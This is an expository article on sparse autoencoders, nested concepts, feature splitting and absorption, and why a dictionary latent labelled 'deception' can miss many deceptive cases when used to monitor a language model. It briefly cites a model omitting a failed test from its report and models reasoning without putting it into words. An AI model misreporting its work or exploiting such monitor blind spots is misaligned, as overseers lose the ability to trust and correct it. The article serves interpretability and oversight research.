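# Nested and hierarchical concepts in learned feature dictionaries and their effects on oversight

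## How a sparse dictionary represents concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. The result is a dictionary of directions that should each stand for one concept, such as French text, bugs in code or deception. The usual dictionary is flat, meaning it doesn't record how the directions relate to one another. But concepts nest. A comma is a kind of punctuation mark, and concealment is a kind of deception. With nested concepts, training for sparsity can replace a broad entry with several narrow ones, or it can keep a broad entry that fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. Anyone who relies on that entry to monitor a model will miss those cases.

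### Directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on a small model trained on children's stories, whose activations have 768 numbers. Activations in large models have thousands.

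Looked at one by one, these numbers tend to be illegible, since a single number may rise for several unrelated things. SAEs rest on the assumption that the meaningful unit is a direction in the space of activations. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length one that belongs to one concept, and each weight α gives the strength of that concept in the activation. The dot product of x with d approximates the weight. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses have such directions, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The survey lists reported directions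 for concepts including deception, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably handles many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the model fits in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. In a plane, three evenly spread directions are 120 degrees apart, and each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. High-dimensional spaces allow many directions with much less overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.04 in size, so a model can hold far more than 768 concepts with modest interference, provided that only a few are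 present at once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial test bed for SAEs, has 16,384 known concept directions in 768 dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that neurons can have several unrelated meanings without it. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence. He reports that after ordinary improvements in architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. If he is right about networks in general, there are fewer mixed meanings to untangle, so there is less reason to train a second network to do it.

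### The autoencoder

In the 1990s, neuroscientists described natural images as sums of a few elements from a large learned set. Older methods search for the best combination separately for each input, which is too slow for the volume of activations that a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that computes the combination in one pass. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) was among the first papers to apply this to language models, and a team at Anthropic did so in the same year. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries.

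Two equations define the network:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The units of the dictionary are its latents. Each latent has one row in the encoder matrix W_enc, and the dot product of that row with the activation x measures how far x points in the row's direction. The bias b_enc shifts this value up or down. In its simplest version, the function σ then sets negative values to zero, so f is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. A latent is active, or "fires", when its number in f is above zero. It then adds its column of the decoder matrix W_dec, scaled by that number, to the reconstruction x̂.

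Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds λ for each unit of latent activity. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low (its average over inputs is the L0), but they use the L1 penalty as a substitute because a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The network could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every number in f tiny and every decoder column long. Designers therefore fix the columns at length one or include their length in the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct limit called TopK, which replaces the penalty by keeping the k largest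 latent values for each input and setting the rest to zero. Common values of k run from 32 to about 150.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have only two numbers, and that the model represents two concepts at right angles, "French" along d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and "food" along d₂ = (0.8, −0.6). A token in a French recipe has the activation 2d₁ + d₂ = (2, 1). Each number mixes the two concepts. The first, for instance, is 1.2 from French plus 0.8 from food. Suppose also that an SAE has two latents, with d₁ and d₂ as their encoder rows and decoder columns, and that all biases are zero.

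f₁ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

f₂ = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1

x̂ = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

The SAE has recovered both weights, and the reconstruction is exact. For a token in an English recipe, with activation 3d₂ = (2.4, −1.8), the first latent's value is 1.44 − 1.44 = 0, as it should be, and the second's is 3.

Sparsity can make the reconstruction less accurate. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the French recipe is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, even though the reconstruction has no error. Lowering both encoder biases to −0.05 reduces the readings to 1.95 and 0.95. The error rises to 0.005 and the penalty falls to 0.29. The total is now 0.295, so training moves toward this slightly inaccurate reconstruction, an effect called shrinkage. A TopK limit of one keeps "French" and drops "food", which changes the reconstruction to (1.2, 1.6) and raises the squared error to 1. The food direction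 is still fully present in the activation but missing from the code. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

In real dictionaries, the directions overlap, so each encoder row also responds slightly to neighbouring directions, and the bias (or, in some designs, a learned threshold) has to remove these small false responses. In the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens.

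The loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity, with no reference to French, food or any other meaning. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for what they want, which is a dictionary people can interpret. The loss also has no term for families of concepts. The L1 penalty sums the latents' activations and TopK counts the active latents, so both treat a broad latent and a narrow one that fire together the same as two unrelated latents with the same activations.

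### Latents, concepts and labels

A latent is a unit of the dictionary, with an encoder row and a decoder column. A concept is what a person takes the latent to track. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the link between them is a person's interpretation.

Researchers usually connect a latent to a concept through examples. They run the model over a large body of text, record where the latent fires, and read the passages where it fires most strongly; Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20. When there are millions of latents, a language model does most of the reading. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the language model ten documents on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and has it write a short phrase for the property that only the first ten have.

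Such labels can be too broad or too narrow. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader label "stop" still scores highly on an automated test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picks out Italian subjects almost perfectly but is labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis, which is weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples and better supported if it predicts where the latent will fire in new texts, including deliberately difficult near misses.

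A latent's label can look accurate even when the latent misses many cases of the concept. In classification, precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that are flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts of a model at work involve deception, and a latent fires on 50 transcripts, 48 of them deceptive. Its precision is 48/50, or 0.96, but its recall is only 48/100, or 0.48. A reviewer who reads the 20 transcripts on which the latent fires most strongly will very likely find deception in nearly all of them and label the latent "deception". The reviewer will not see the 52 deceptive transcripts that the latent missed, because those 20 include only transcripts on which it fired. Adding ten random transcripts from the 9,950 on which it did not fire hardly helps, because about 95% of such samples would include none of the missed cases.

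Templeton and colleagues found precision easier to check than recall, which they call sensitivity. To check precision, they had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents against its description. Strong activations fitted well, and weak ones less so. Recall was harder to check because it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, gathered without using the latent. As a basic check, they confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. But a proper noun is an easy case, and it is much less clear what a fair sample of deception would contain.

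Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured part of the gap at scale. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and recorded the latent's sensitivity, the share of new passages on which it fired again. Most latents had high sensitivity, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages do not seem to explain the misses, since human judges could not tell 79 percent of the missed passages from the original examples, compared with 83 percent for genuine examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. These figures cover only common latents, since the method requires at least 15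 examples from two million tokens. They also measure recall on texts that resemble those the latent already fires on, which is an easier test than recall on a whole concept.

### Linear probes

Testing recall on a whole concept requires positive and negative labelled cases collected independently of the dictionary. One can also use these cases to train a linear probe without the dictionary. The probe is a classifier that computes w·x + b from the activation x and flags the input when the result is above zero. The direction w plays the same role as a latent's encoder row, but it is trained directly to detect the labelled concept, with no reconstruction objective or penalty for firing. This makes a probe a natural benchmark for a latent.

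To compare the two with a single number, researchers often use the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the imaginary deception latent above, F1 is 0.64. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so high precision cannot make up for many missed cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) scored latents this way in *A is for Absorption*. They used the task of identifying a word's first letter, which has clear right answers, and found that dictionaries with a low L0 tend to have latents with high precision and low recall.

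Probes have a weakness of their own, which is that someone must choose the concept first. Lee and colleagues recount a case from a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. The model kept track of the board from the current player's side, and the first set of labels did not fit. An SAE needs no labels in advance, and a single training run yields millions of candidate concepts, some of which nobody would have thought to look for. This division of labour holds in 2026. Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a tool for exploring what a model represents and recommend probes or other supervised methods once the target is known, while developers also turn to SAEs in safety assessments: Anthropic used SAE features to study its model Claude Mythos Preview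 during misaligned behaviour, as Peiris (2026) notes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*

### Why an overseer would read a latent for deception

An overseer, meaning any person or system whose job is to notice when a model misbehaves, can read what the model writes, including its written reasoning. This text may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly. A latent labelled "deception" could help because it might fire even when the text looks innocent. When the method was new, Cunningham and colleagues already wrote of a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception. But deception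 includes lies, half-truths, concealment, false promises and feigned weakness, and no single example has all of these. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues contain separate latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The strongest examples for the last of these include lines about waiting years for revenge. A model that leaves a failed test out of its report is also deceiving someone, but its behaviour does not resemble those examples.

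## What it means for one concept to contain another

One concept contains another if the narrower one never appears without the broader one. Every dog is a mammal, so "mammal" contains "dog", and researchers call "mammal" the parent and "dog" the child. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write this as a relation between sets. They give each concept w the set Y(w) of words that have the attribute, and z falls under w if

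Y(z) ⊆ Y(w)

The set Y(mammal) includes the words "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and every word in it is also in Y(animal). The members of such sets could also be tokens in context, images or transcripts. In terms of probability, the definition requires P(parent | child) = 1 but does not constrain P(child | parent). For example, if all concealment is deception and one in ten cases of deception is concealment, then P(deception | concealment) is 1 and P(concealment | deception) is 0.1.

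### Relations that resemble nesting

A wheel is part of a car, but the concept "wheel" is not a child of the concept "car", because a photograph of a loose wheel has no car in it. Any implication runs from the whole to the part, since a photograph of an entire car normally shows a wheel. The literature doesn't always separate part-whole relations from parent-child ones. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study "Japan is part of Eastern Asia" alongside "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". Mixing the two relations does little harm for places, because "in Japan" does imply "in Asia". It would do more harm with deception, because copying a file can be one step of a deceptive scheme without being a kind of deception.

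Correlation is weaker than implication. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, one concept is present in 25 percent of inputs and another in 5 percent. If the two are independent, they appear together in 1.25 percent of inputs, or a quarter of the inputs that contain the rarer concept. A positive correlation could raise that share to a half or nine tenths. If the more common concept is the parent of the rarer one, the share is 100 percent, because the child appears only where the parent does.

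"Red" and "triangle" are independent, so neither contains the other, even though they often occur together. "Red triangle" implies both and is formally a child of each. Unlike "dog", it adds nothing to its parents, because anything that is both red and a triangle is a red triangle, whereas a mammal that is also a pet may be a cat. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent for "red triangle" as a defect, called feature composition. Such a latent can lower L0 without making the reconstruction worse, but the dictionary then lacks the two simpler concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a better outcome, in which attributes such as "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share one latent for "yellow" and have further latents for the rest of their meaning.

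### Hard cases

Suppose that 95 percent of concealment is deceptive, and the other 5 percent is things like keeping a password private. On the strict definition, concealment is then not a child of deception. One can narrow the child to "concealment meant to mislead", which restores the implication, or accept 95 percent as close enough. Empirical work generally accepts a threshold, because labels contain errors and latents misfire. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a low threshold, under which an implication holds if the parent's latent fires on at least half of the child's tokens.

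The relaxed version is no longer transitive. If 95 percent of birds can fly, "bird" is nearly a child of "can fly", and "penguin" is a child of "bird", but no penguin can fly. A very common concept also qualifies as a parent too easily, since a concept present in 95 percent of all inputs will accompany 95 percent of the cases of any concept independent of it.

A child concept can also have two parents. A forged invoice is both a deception and a financial crime, and neither of those contains the other. Set inclusion allows this, but the result is a graph and not a tree, because each concept in a tree has at most one parent. A tree would place the forged invoice under deception or under financial crime and drop the other link. WordNet, the database of English word meanings from which most of these studies take their hierarchies, is itself a graph. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept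 Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, had to turn it into a tree by choosing one parent for each word to make the paths from the root as long as possible. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, assume a single parent from the start.

"Pool" covers both swimming and billiards. The string of letters contains both uses, much as "starts with S" contains "short", but no single meaning contains them, because the two uses have no sense in common. Park and colleagues work with sets of words, so "pool" would belong to both the games and the places to swim, whatever the sentence is about. Nava and Wyart excluded words with several senses. Activations handle such words better because they come from words in context. The example also exposes a gap in the definition. Any union of sets contains each of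 those sets, so "dog or sandwich" is formally a parent of "dog". Implication is necessary for nesting, but it doesn't guarantee that the parent is a concept anyone would recognise.

### Parent and child as vectors

If concepts are directions, nesting should show in how the directions relate. Park and colleagues start from what a direction ought to do when someone adds it to an activation. A language model has an output vector g for each word in its vocabulary, and it scores each candidate for the next word by the dot product of g with the activation at the last layer. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds of a mammal word against a bird word, or it would stand for a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Adding a times v_animal multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by

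exp(a v_animal · (g_dog − g_eagle))

This factor is 1 only if both words have the same dot product with v_animal. So every animal word must have the same dot product with the vector, while for all other words it is zero, given a suitable choice of origin. From these requirements Park and colleagues prove that a child vector is the parent vector plus a difference at right angles to it:

v_mammal = v_animal + δ, with v_animal · δ = 0

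Each level down a branch adds the difference between a concept's vector and its parent's, so the vector for "polar bear" is the sum of these differences, one per level. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that, in image embeddings, "polar bear" minus "bear" can be read as something like white fur.

To test the prediction, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in the model Gemma-2B, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. They first whitened the output vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. The differences were close to orthogonal, as predicted. The published version adds results for LLaMA-3.

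The pattern may come too easily, however. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports it for categories of unrelated objects, for "joy" and "sadness", and for random output vectors from no trained model at all. Whitening pushes the vocabulary toward right angles, and random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The critique illustrates this with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are mutually orthogonal. Give them length one, declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a alone is a "lant". The method of Park and colleagues then yields v_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and v_lant = a, so

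v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The hierarchy is meaningless and the orthogonality is exact.

One of the criticised researchers replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a shorter post with the same objection. Pairing concepts with random parents does not produce zero dot products, so high dimension alone can't explain them. Random words do produce them if the child's words are a subset of the parent's, as with the bleggs. The team therefore split the data so that the parent and child estimates no longer relied on the same words. In the extreme case, the blegg vector would come from b and c only, and the dot product would be 0 − 1/2. After the split, only the real hierarchy stayed orthogonal. This is reasonable evidence that words in a real category share a direction, unlike words in a random collection.

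*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same relations in 25 vision models and 19 language models. It represents each concept as the average of its members, again in whitened spaces, and takes the parent-child pairs from WordNet.

| Vectors compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Child and parent | about 0.72 |
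| Child minus parent, and parent | about 0 |
| Child minus parent, and sibling minus parent | about −0.30 |

The pattern holds at every layer. If the difference between a child vector and its parent is exactly orthogonal to the parent, a cosine of 0.72 between child and parent means the difference is about 0.96 times as long as the parent. Roughly half of the child's squared length then comes from the parent and half from the difference. The negative value for siblings is expected if a parent lies near the average of its children, because the differences then roughly cancel. Four evenly spread children would give −0.33. But if the parent is exactly the average, its dot products with the differences also sum to zero, however the children are arranged, so a mean near zero is weaker evidence of orthogonality than it looks.

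The high cosine similarity between parent and child vectors is a difficulty for SAEs. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are nearly collinear, so a dictionary may struggle to separate them. A dictionary made of "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would avoid the problem.

### Intermediate layers and word statistics

The method of Park and colleagues applies only to the last layer and to concepts that single words can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that it's unclear how to define "truthfulness" or "sycophancy" this way, and "deception" presumably raises the same difficulty. Sakata and colleagues removed some of these limits. They used four models from the Llama and Qwen families and included names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy,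 they learned a linear map from the child's activation at an intermediate layer to the parent's. They tested the maps on branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa after training on the other continents.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent in 52 percent of cases for research topics and 93 percent for organisations. Some errors were consistent with the hierarchy and others were not. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but still in Eastern Asia, and it classed a dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one parent and added another, such as changing "part of France" to "part of Germany" in the activation for Paris. This shifted Llama's prediction as intended in 35 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the domain, but it often failed in Qwen3 14B. The relevant information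 occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions, mostly different ones for each domain. Hierarchy can therefore be read from intermediate layers, though Sakata and colleagues did not test whether differences are orthogonal to parents there.

Nava and Wyart propose that this geometry comes from how often words occur together. Words that are close together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often, and this effect weakens roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. Older word embeddings such as word2vec depend almost entirely on these co-occurrence counts. Nava and Wyart prove that, for a regular tree, such embeddings separate broad branches along their strongest directions and finer branches along weaker ones. In their example, one direction splits animals from plants, and the next ones split birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's output vectors show a similar order.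 Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors computed from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. The child-minus-parent differences were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, but not when the parents were shuffled.

Near-orthogonality is therefore not evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, or that it arranges concepts this way so that it can adjust one level without disturbing another. Nava and Wyart still call the geometry real and robust, and an SAE has to represent the vectors it receives, whatever produced them. The successful interventions of Sakata and colleagues also suggest that models sometimes use the arrangement. The theory covers only word vectors, and does not yet explain how training shapes a transformer's activations in context, which are what a monitor would read.

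### Recognising a pair in a dictionary

In a dictionary of latents, nobody has supplied the sets Y(w). The usual substitute is to compare where two latents fire. Cao and colleagues call this criterion activation coverage. For a candidate parent p and child c,

coverage(p, c) = (number of inputs on which p and c both fire) / (number of inputs on which c fires)

and the pair counts as parent and child if the result exceeds a threshold. This is an estimate of P(parent | child), with the firing of a latent in place of the presence of a concept.

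Latents are imperfect stand-ins for concepts, so replacing concepts with latents changes the measured coverage. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* takes a first letter as the parent and a two-letter prefix as the child. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so true coverage is 1. In a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, measured coverage was 0.41 at an L0 of 40 and 0.91 at an L0 of 160. A strict threshold would reject a perfectly nested pair of concepts in the sparser dictionary because the parent latent often fails to fire. But in a denser code, with an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens of 8.9 different letters on average, so it would also cover many prefixes that start with other letters.

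Cao and colleagues found false parents in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early language model. One latent fired on 20 percent of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction closely matched the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the interpretable, rarely firing latents they paired with it had perfect coverage, so this criterion made it a parent of most of them. Correcting for chance would not remove this false parent, since chance predicts a coverage of only 0.2.

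Coverage can also fail when the parent is more selective. One such latent fired mainly on expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. It had three children under the coverage formula. Two fired on special cases of the same theme, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those political tokens, but the formula counts any value above zero. Giving less weight to weak activations may not fix this. When Cao and colleagues compared four versions of a related score, the yes-or-no version without scaling found the most coherent pairs. They also report an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, a design whose first latents must reconstruct the input on their own.

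Their remedy is a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. Let d_p and d_c be the decoder directions of the two latents, and d* the true direction of the child concept. The score is

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

A high score requires both latents to point toward the child concept, so that each helps reconstruct it. In the geometry of Park and colleagues, for example, if d* has a cosine of 0.72 with the parent and the child latent adds exactly the orthogonal difference, the two dot products are 0.72 and 0.69, and the score is 0.69. A parent unrelated to the child scores about zero, even if it fires every time.

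Cao and colleagues estimate d* using the weights of a linear probe trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all others. The child's own encoder row would not work, because when a parent latent already supplies the shared part of the reconstruction, the child's encoder learns to avoid the parent's direction. Its dot product with d_p is then near zero for true and false parents alike. In their larger comparisons, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe. The dense latent ranked only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600. The time latent matched the probes for its two genuine children well, but matched the probe for political parties poorly.

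The reconstruction condition cannot replace coverage. For the child latent that represents "Monday", the time latent was only the third-best match to the probe. A latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", came second, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". By direction alone, the prefix latent would be a better parent than the time latent. Coverage is supposed to exclude it, because a parent must fire wherever the child does.

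Even together, the two conditions describe latents more than concepts. The probe learns from the tokens on which the child latent fires, so if a "concealment" latent fires on only half of the cases of concealment, the supposedly true direction d* comes from that half alone.

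## How a broad feature splits into narrow ones

To record a parent concept and its children, a dictionary needs a latent for each, but large dictionaries often have none for the parent. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as a dictionary grows or becomes sparser. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training dictionaries of several sizes on one small language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

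One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. They learned from the split that the model made a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller one gives a less specific summary of them.

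### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of feature splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, two latents matched the probe for "starts with L". One fires on tokens that begin with lowercase l and the other on tokens that begin with capital L.

To find such cases systematically, they used k-sparse probing, which limits a linear probe to k latents. They trained a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. They increased k from 1 to 15, one latent at a time, and counted an added latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspection, having seen jumps of 0.05 to 0.1 in clear cases. For "L" the score jumped between k = 1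 and k = 2, while for "N" it stayed nearly flat. By this measure, splits became more common as L0 fell.

The method works best when the pieces are few. Suppose a concept splits evenly between two latents that never fire wrongly. One latent has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and adding the other raises F1 to 1. With n equal pieces, the largest jump is

2n / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

which drops below 0.03 at n = 64. A concept in 64 or more equal pieces would therefore show no split at all. Like any probe, the method also depends on labelled cases of the broad concept.

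### The price of a broad latent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when narrow latents are cheaper than a broad one. Their model gives the parent a direction v of length one and each child the vector v + αr, with the difference at right angles to the parent, as in the geometry of Park and colleagues. Each child has its own r, of length one and at right angles to the others, and α sets how far a child departs from its parent. When k children are active at once, the activation is

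x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The loss for a code is its squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. This differs from the L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly the latents activate.

Consider a dictionary that has a latent for each child and none for the parent. It reconstructs x exactly with k active latents, at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent latent needs one active latent, but it loses all the differences between children. Each lost difference adds α² to the error, so the cost is α²k + λ. The broad latent is cheaper when α²k + λ < λk, which means

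λ > λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the costs are as follows.

| Active children (k) | Cost with narrow latents | Cost with the broad latent | Broad latent cheaper when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | 0.25 + λ | never |
| 2 | 2λ | 0.50 + λ | λ > 0.50 |
| 4 | 4λ | 1.00 + λ | λ > 0.33 |

A broad latent reduces the sparsity penalty by standing in for several active children at once. When only one child is active, a broad latent and a narrow one incur the same penalty, but only the broad one makes an error, so the narrow one gives a lower loss at any finite λ. (Above λ = 1.25, leaving the input out of the code gives the lowest loss, but the broad latent is still worse than the narrow one.) Children that exclude one another therefore always displace their parent, as long as the dictionary has room for them. Many families of features are mutually exclusive, such as commas and question marks,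 tokens that do and don't start with a capital letter, and the days of the week. In the comments on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents for GPT-2 small had split into individual days in a dictionary of 49,152.

This also explains the link between splitting and low L0 in the first-letter data. In the model, a higher sparsity penalty favours the broad latent only when several children are active together. Capital and lowercase initials never occur on the same token, so a higher penalty doesn't favour the broad latent here, and sparser dictionaries need not split less.

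The theorem compares only two pure strategies, a dictionary of children and a dictionary with the parent alone. A compromise is to keep the parent and add latents for the differences, so that a dog activates "animal" and "dog minus animal". With one active child, the penalty is then 2λ, compared with λ for a single "dog" latent. The ranking is the same under an L1 penalty. With α = 0.5, the two latents have a total activity of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while one latent pointing along v + αr has an activity of √1.25, or about 1.12. Zhang and colleagues also consider keeping the parent with latents for only some of the differences, and find no value of λ at which this beats both pure strategies.

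In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the collapse of children into a parent, where a broad latent takes over from narrow ones. This can be confusing, because Chanin and colleagues use the word for a narrow latent taking over some of a broad latent's cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not predict absorption in Chanin's sense.

### Tests of the threshold

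To check the formula, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial activations for 30 combinations of family size and α². For each, they computed both losses and recorded the sparsity penalty at which the broad latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. All 30 penalties were within about 5 percent of the prediction. This mostly checks the arithmetic, because no network was trained. As a better test, they trained SAEs on such data with a TopK limit. The switch from narrow to broad latents came within one step of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences, so real training can produce the compromise that the loss comparison rules out.

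The first test in the language model Pythia-160m failed. Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to the prediction that, across 50 WordNet families, those with a higher threshold would collapse onto one latent less often, and they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. They fed in the members of each family one word at a time and measured how often the same latent was the most active. The correlation was +0.41. They attribute this to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to agree by chance. A more basic problem is that they used family size as k, but a single-word input presumably has k = 1, for which the theorem gives no threshold.

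They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. After fixing the method on one set of families, they applied it to new ones and found correlations with the threshold of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, in the predicted direction. Random groups of words did not show this pattern. But these correlations hold family size constant, and the estimated threshold then depends only on how much the members differ from one another. Families with more varied members therefore had a weaker shared direction in the dictionary, relative to their members, which one might expect without any theory about the sparsity penalty. The Pythia tests also didn't vary this penalty, so the claim that it determines whether latents are broad or narrow rests on the artificial data.

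### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell (2026) makes a more general argument in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He derives conditions that the latents must satisfy if no small change can lower the L1 loss. These conditions imply that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. A "Labrador" latent, for example, fires only when "dog" is active. Replacing "dog" with one latent per breed removes the problem, because the breeds are mutually exclusive.

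Dorrell checked this on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair broke the condition on text like the training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that marks French loan words in English fired so widely on French text that it was active everywhere a grammatical latent was. The test is lenient, since a pair passes if the narrower latent fires strongly without the broader one on a single token. Still, the result gives a reason to expect few strict parent-child pairs in an ordinary dictionary, even if the model's own concepts include many.

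The same reasoning applies at the next level down. If an input activates two latents, a single latent pointing in the input's direction could represent it with less total activity. Dorrell shows that if latents are unlimited, there is an optimal dictionary with one latent for every input. Extra latents can lower the loss even when they are untrained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

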